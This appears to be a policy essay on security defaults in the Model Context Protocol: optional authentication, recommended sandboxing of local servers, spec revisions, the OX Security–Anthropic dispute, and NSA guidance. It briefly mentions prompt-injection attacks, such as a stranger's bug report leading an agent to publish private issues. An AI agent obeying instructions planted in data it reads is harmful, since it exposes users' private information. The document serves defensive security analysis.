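Inconvenience probably does more to explain why people go without sandboxing than why they go without authentication, where forgotten demos and weak incentives may matter as much. A survey could help separate these causes by asking the owners of open servers whether they had tried to add a login, and what stopped them. For sandboxing, researchers still need to measure how long an ordinary user takes to write a working policy for an MCP server, and how often the server fails during the following month. The figures from Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI are no substitute, because they describe coding agents and come from companies whose own engineers built the sandbox.

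## Who sets the default now, and who should?

The people who could add a login or a sandbox often lose little when it is missing, so it matters whether anyone can require them to add it. MCP's rules mostly leave the choice to them. A server's developer or operator decides whether it needs a login, and the maker of the AI application decides whether local servers start in a sandbox. The protocol's maintainers have tightened the login rules several times but still don't require a login. They require some applications to ask the user before installing a local server, but only recommend running it in a sandbox.

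### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP uses "MUST" for an obligation, "SHOULD" for a recommendation and "MAY" for a free choice, following BCP 14, a guide to wording that many internet standards share.

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) gives "must" its formal meaning as a requirement only when the word is in capitals. One of MCP's best-known safety rules, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", has it in lower case, so on a strict reading an assistant that runs tools without asking still conforms. The Model Context Protocol overview had the same lower-case wording in mid-July 2026, two weeks before the current revision.

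### Five revisions

| Revision | Logins | Other security changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No common method; client and server may agree on their own | A warning that tools can run any code |
| March 2025 | First OAuth 2.1 rules, optional | Labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive |
| June 2025 | Clients must request tokens for one named server | First page of security guidance |
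| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents recommended | Consent required before one-click installation of a local server |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer; dynamic registration deprecated | Roots, a way to tell a server which folders to work in, deprecated |

According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the maintainers left authentication out of the first revision but were considering how to add it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that they designed MCP for a single application talking to a process on the same machine, where a login would have achieved little. But the first revision also let clients reach servers over HTTP, so remote servers had no common login method for four months.

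The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added a "comprehensive authorization framework" and a new way of sending messages over HTTP. The revision assumed that a server's login was at the server's own web address, so for a server at `api.example.com/v1/mcp`, the client looked for login details at the top level of `api.example.com`. A company that used an outside login service could have its MCP server act as a go-between, issuing its own tokens and tying each one to a token from the outside service.

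That was a lot to ask of a team that only wanted to offer a few tools. The June revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), made the MCP server a "resource server", which checks tokens and tells clients where to get them, and left issuing tokens to an authorization server. The issue tracker's team could now use the company's existing login service if it supported the required features. The revision also introduced audience binding.

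Dynamic registration shows why the maintainers might hesitate to make a login method compulsory. They strongly recommended it in March 2025, lowered it from SHOULD to MAY in November, and deprecated it in July 2026. If the first rules had said MUST, every remote server would have had to build, and then replace, a method that Zhou and colleagues later found open to abuse on nearly every server they tested.

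Replacement is also slow. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) introduced a policy of keeping deprecated features for at least twelve months, and Jaiswal gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. A stricter rule in the next revision would not change existing servers until their developers adopted that revision.

### Is OAuth mandatory for remote servers?

Many people believe that OAuth is mandatory in MCP. Jaiswal, writing on the website of the foundation that looks after MCP, listed OAuth 2.1 as a new requirement in the draft of the July 2026 revision, though he advised readers to check the final text. The software company Hyrax (2026) claimed that the November 2025 revision had already made OAuth mandatory for servers that use HTTP.

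Both are wrong. All four revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) since March 2025, including the current one, contain the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." A remote server that does support authorization SHOULD follow MCP's OAuth rules, which makes them a recommendation rather than a requirement. The tracker's operator could therefore conform while leaving the server open, or while accepting a static API key if there was a valid reason to depart from the recommendation. The detailed obligations, such as rejecting tokens issued for another server, apply once the operator chooses MCP's own login.

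The error is easy to make because most of the sentences that follow contain a MUST. Anyone who skips the introduction to the November 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol can mistake "MCP servers MUST implement OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata" for a rule that applies to every server. Hyrax also claimed that 91.5% of servers were not running the login layer. It appears to have subtracted Astrix's 8.5% from 100, but Astrix's figure did not measure servers' own logins.

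MCP does address server security. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, which covers messages sent over a network, servers SHOULD implement "proper authentication for all connections". They also MUST check the Origin header, which identifies the web page that sent a request, and servers on a user's own machine SHOULD accept connections only from that machine. The last two measures protect a local HTTP server from hostile web pages like the one in the MCP Inspector attack.

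One page makes authorization optional, while another recommends authentication for every HTTP server. A developer who reads only the first may not realise that leaving out a login needs a reason. The Model Context Protocol tutorial gives more practical advice, recommending authorization when a server handles a user's own data, when someone needs a record of who did what, or when a company has strict access controls. The issue tracker clearly qualifies, and a public weather server probably doesn't.

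The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 to let AI agents work together, is slightly stricter about authentication. In version 0.3 of its specification, from July 2025, an agent publishes a card that can list the login methods it accepts. The server must then authenticate every request according to that list, and clients send credentials in ordinary HTTP headers. Listing a method is optional, though, so A2A also lets the operator decide whether to require authentication. It has no counterpart to MCP's local servers, because A2A agents communicate over a network.

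### Consent is required, a sandbox is recommended

Some AI applications let people install a local server by clicking a link. The link contains the command that starts the server, and in early versions of this feature, the application could run that command without showing it to the user. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 2025) proposed requiring applications to show the command and get the user's consent before running it. The code editors VS Code and Cursor already asked for consent, but MCP did not require other applications to. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) dates the consent rule to the November 2025 revision of MCP.

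Under the current Model Context Protocol guidance, an application with one-click installation MUST show the user the full command it will run, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for the user to approve or cancel. It SHOULD run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges and let the user grant more, such as access to a specific folder. The sandboxing recommendation is close to the safe default that advocates want, but an application's maker can set it aside for a good reason.

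If the developer installs her file converter this way, the dialog shows a command that downloads a package by name and runs it. She can check the name for a misspelling, but the command doesn't show which files the package will open. Delimarsky accepts that people may approve malicious commands despite the warning, and mentions sandboxing as an additional layer. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so people are even more likely to approve one that looks harmless.

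The rule also doesn't cover applications whose users add servers by editing a settings file. That makes some sense, since those users entered the command themselves, but many will have copied it from a web page. In November 2025 the authorization rules linked to the guidance as part of the specification, but in July 2026 they linked to it among the site's tutorials. A maker who wanted to ignore it could now argue that a tutorial can't impose obligations.

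The July revision also deprecated Roots, the closest thing MCP had to a file permission. Roots let a client tell a server which folders to work in, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had listed support for it under sandboxing in its table of controls. But Roots didn't enforce those limits, so a malicious converter could have ignored them. The maintainers now suggest passing folders as tool arguments or putting them in the server's settings, which restrains a malicious server no better. Losing Roots makes little difference to security, though it removes a ready-made place for a host to record the folder limits it should enforce.

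### What do products do by default?

Since the sandboxing rule is only a recommendation, the companies and volunteers who build AI applications decide whether to sandbox tools by default. According to its July 2026 documentation, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had sandboxing off by default, so a new user who connected a tool got no confinement without changing the settings.

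Other products have a sandbox, but MCP servers run outside it. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor apply to the agent's own commands. Users had to switch on Claude Code's when Anthropic launched it in October 2025, while Cursor's needs no setup on a Mac. Claude Cowork's virtual machine no longer includes local MCP servers either.

A product can therefore be "sandboxed by default" without its sandbox covering the developer's converter. Once she switches on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers a file conversion run as a shell command, but not one run by calling the converter through MCP.

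One reason for the difference is that a coding agent keeps writing new commands that nobody has reviewed, whereas the user chose to install each MCP server. Another is that the makers know which folder a coding agent should work in, but not what an unfamiliar server needs. Still, the user's choice to install a server is weak evidence that it is safe, and even a server built in good faith can open the wrong file when the model passes it arguments that a stranger wrote.

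A single release can change a product's defaults, which is one advantage they have over the specification. Langflow turned off automatic login for new installations in version 1.13.0 in October 2026, without waiting for any change to MCP.

### OX Security and Anthropic: is running any command a flaw?

In 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how MCP's official software kits start local servers. A program gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it. OX showed that some products let outsiders supply that command and so take control of the machine. It considered this a design flaw in MCP and argued that fixing the kits would protect every product built on them. Anthropic said the behaviour was expected and declined to change the design, because it held developers responsible for what they allow into the command.

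Anthropic's position has a sound basis. A local server is a program, so the host has to run a command to start it, and the specification has included a warning since 2024 that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". When the developer starts her converter, she wants the host to run that command. The affected products were flawed because they let someone other than the user choose the command. LiteLLM's preview feature had the same flaw.

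OX's best argument is that developers keep making the same mistake. When many developers independently misuse an interface, its designers can often prevent more harm by changing it than by writing another warning. Developers who build on an official kit may also assume that the kit already protects against the obvious dangers.

A list of permitted commands would offer limited protection, because many local servers start with `python` or with a tool that downloads and runs packages. Allowing either would allow nearly anything, as with the broad Python rules that some Codex users had written.

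Sandboxing would better address both parties' concerns. If the kit started every local server with no network access and an empty folder, Anthropic could keep treating command execution as expected behavior, and an outsider who supplied a command would gain much less. The gateway would still need to check who may add a server, because an outsider could otherwise request a more permissive sandbox policy along with the command.

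### Should the protocol leave security to its users?

The maintainers' view rests on a statement in the first revision, later quoted by the NSA, that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The best argument for this view is that MCP is used in very different settings. A rule that suits a company's customer database would burden someone connecting a model to a public timetable. A server may already run inside a cloud provider's virtual machine, where a second sandbox could add trouble and little protection. And if a specification imposes a duty that nobody can check, careless developers claim to comply without doing the work that careful ones take on.

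The sentence covers less than people assume, because the principles it refers to concern only user consent, data privacy, tool safety and a feature that let servers use the client's model. MCP had no login rules when the maintainers wrote it. A server can enforce a login by refusing requests without a token. So although the sentence describes sandboxing fairly, it doesn't justify leaving authentication optional.

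It also doesn't settle whether sandboxing should be a MUST. The maintainers required a consent dialog even though a server can't tell from the messages it receives whether the user saw one. Delimarsky noted that the rule governs how clients behave and doesn't change the message format. A sandboxing rule could work the same way. But a sandbox is harder to build than a dialog and more likely to break servers, so the case against requiring one has to rest on those two problems.

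The NSA was more critical of the division of labour in its May 2026 guidance. It wrote that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model" and compared MCP to early web protocols, whose loose designs left each developer to work out what was safe. It reported that many implementations omit authentication, and that those with a login often don't separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. It also objected that MCP offers no way to isolate services from one another.

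In one of the NSA's examples, a developer puts a weather server online without restrictions, which is reasonable for weather data. Later someone extends it to look up the people or equipment at each location. The server now handles sensitive data, but nobody revisits the original decision. An optional login helps only if someone notices that the server now needs one. If the login had been on by default, the developer would have had to justify switching it off, and the extended server might never have been open.

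The NSA's analysts overstated the gap when they wrote that the core specification doesn't mandate anything about how tokens expire or get replaced. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required authorization servers to replace refresh tokens for clients that can't store a secret securely, and it recommended short-lived access tokens. These rules apply only where the operator has chosen MCP's login.

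Most of the guidance is for organisations that can't wait for a better protocol. The NSA advises them to choose servers that are still maintained, since MCP's own documentation lists some popular ones that aren't. It also recommends auditing the code with the strictest available review and keeping an internal register of approved servers. This is sensible for a bank with a security team, but it doesn't change the default for the developer with a converter on her laptop, who has no such team.

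The Coalition for Secure AI argues for layers of protection, each covering what the others miss. Its paper sorts the threats to MCP into twelve categories and matches controls to each. By its table, identity checks, access control or sandboxing help with five of them, such as improper authentication and failures to isolate a network service. The other seven call for different measures:

- Instructions hidden in data need filtering and separation of contexts.
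- Tampered servers need proof of where their code came from.
- Approval fatigue needs better interface design.
- Invisible agent activity needs logs.

This is the strongest reason not to stop at sandboxing and built-in authentication, and it fits the evidence from the GitHub and WhatsApp attacks, which got past both. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes between servers on the user's machine, servers that one customer uses and servers that many customers share, and expects the controls to vary between them. The weakness of the Coalition's approach as a proposal for defaults is that somebody still has to choose from a long list of controls, and a small team may implement none of them. The Coalition wrote mainly for the people who build and deploy MCP systems, and described the protocol's maintainers as a longer-term audience.

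Errico, Ngiam and Sojan go further on confinement in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). They call for mandatory containers, along with logins for each user, checks on inputs and outputs, and private registries or gateways. Making containers mandatory protects people who would ignore a recommendation. A container also limits what a malicious server can do before anyone has recognised the threat, and users don't have to judge every package themselves.

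The call for mandatory containers is most convincing inside a company, which can refuse to run anything outside a container and has staff to maintain the container images. For everyone else, someone would have to enforce the requirement. Cowork's experience is also a reason to allow other kinds of sandbox, since a lighter one might break fewer servers.

### What can a protocol check?

A client can partly check a server's login process through the messages they exchange. Before the developer's assistant trusts the tracker, its client can send a request without a token and see whether the tracker refuses it. The client can then try an invented token, which would have exposed LiteLLM's flaw. It can also read the authorization server's metadata and stop if PKCE is missing. Each side enforces the rules by refusing to continue, so a developer who implements them incorrectly finds out when connections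 fail.

The client can check whether a server demands a token, but little else about its login. To test whether the tracker rejects tokens meant for the calendar, the client would have to send it a calendar token, which could leak that token. The client also can't tell whether the tracker limits each lookup to the right customer, which Asana's server failed to do. A rule that every remote server must demand a token would therefore be easy to enforce, but it would not guarantee a secure login.

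MCP messages don't show whether a program is sandboxed. MCP could add a field in which a program declares that it is, but a malicious program would declare it falsely. Likewise, the tracker can't find out whether the assistant calling it has sandboxed the other tools on the developer's laptop.

The host doesn't need a message about a local server's sandbox, though, because it starts the process and can apply the limits itself. No one else has a way to confirm that a given host does this.

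A test outside the protocol could provide one. A tester would write a harmless local server that tries to open a planted file and contact an outside address, install it in each AI application with the default settings, and publish the results. Huang and colleagues used a planted credential in much the same way to test individual tools. The maintainers also have some experience of setting standards beyond the specification, since they sort the official software kits into tiers with requirements for which features each must support (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Similar tiers for AI applications could include a sandbox test.

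### Clients, operating systems, registries and employers

| Who enforces | Logins | Sandboxes | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI applications | Can warn about a remote server that answers without a token | Can start each local server confined | Other applications, and users who switch the limit off |
| Operating systems | Can do little | Can confine a program whichever application starts it | Programs with no policy, or a very broad one |
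| Registries | Can test remote servers before listing them | Can ask for a list of permissions, but can't apply it | Servers that change later or never apply |
| Employers | Can allow only approved servers and company logins | Can set rules on company machines | Everyone who works elsewhere |

Operating systems offer the firmest confinement, because it would still apply if the developer moved her list of servers to another assistant. Phones already confine apps this way, but a desktop system won't restrict the converter until someone supplies a policy. Operating-system makers could confine MCP servers by default, but they would first need a reliable way to recognise them, because the system treats a local server like any other program.

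Registries are well placed to check servers before people install them. According to the charter of one Model Context Protocol (MCP) discussion group, MCP's maintainers have left server identity and provenance to the groups working on its registry. A registry could refuse to list a remote server that handles personal data without a login. But a check can become outdated, for example if the server moves to a different host under the same name, and users can always add servers that no registry lists.

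Employers gained most from the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers at many companies had connected a dozen servers to their coding agents before IT staff could raise any questions. The protocol's announcement explains that each HTTP request now names the tool in a header, so a company's gateway can allow a project tracker's search tool and block the one that deletes projects.

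A dishonest client might name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body of the request, so servers that read the body must reject any request where the two differ. Gateways that rely on the header should also reject requests made under older versions of MCP, because servers running those versions don't compare the two. A server's developer can also have selected arguments copied into headers. If the tracker copied the project name this way, the gateway could block comments on public projects, which would have prevented the stranger's bug report from causing private issues to be published there.

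None of this affects the converter, because its messages pass between two processes on the laptop and never reach the gateway. To confine local servers, an employer has to manage the machines they run on, for instance by permitting only certain applications or requiring a container. The revision also made server developers responsible for checking the state handles that clients return, as the security company Akamai points out.

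### Who should set it?

The protocol should set the default for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues have called for stricter wording, and the best version would probably say that a remote server MUST require authentication unless its operator has deliberately marked it as public. The weather server's operator could keep it open by marking it as public. If an operator forgot to require a login, any client could detect the violation and warn the user before sending anything. Under this rule, employees' AI assistants might have alerted the company that accidentally exposed its customer database.

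The rule shouldn't require OAuth for every server. The maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, and a small service with a strong, limited key is far safer than one whose developer gave up on authentication. It would make sense to require some form of authentication first and keep the detailed OAuth rules for servers that use it.

For local servers, the maker of the AI application should set the default, because it starts the process and can show the user what access a server requests. But if each maker decides alone, the first to confine every server will also be the first whose users complain that their tools have stopped working, and some of those users will switch to a rival. If MCP required sandboxing instead of only recommending it, all makers who wanted to claim compliance would face the same complaints, and server developers would have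 a reason to list the access their tools need.

That rule would need exceptions for servers that can't work in a sandbox, and the user would have to grant them knowingly, one server at a time. Introducing the rule would also be risky before anyone has measured how many popular servers break under a reasonable policy. The maintainers could begin with newly installed servers, as they did with the consent dialog, so that an update wouldn't disable tools people already rely on.
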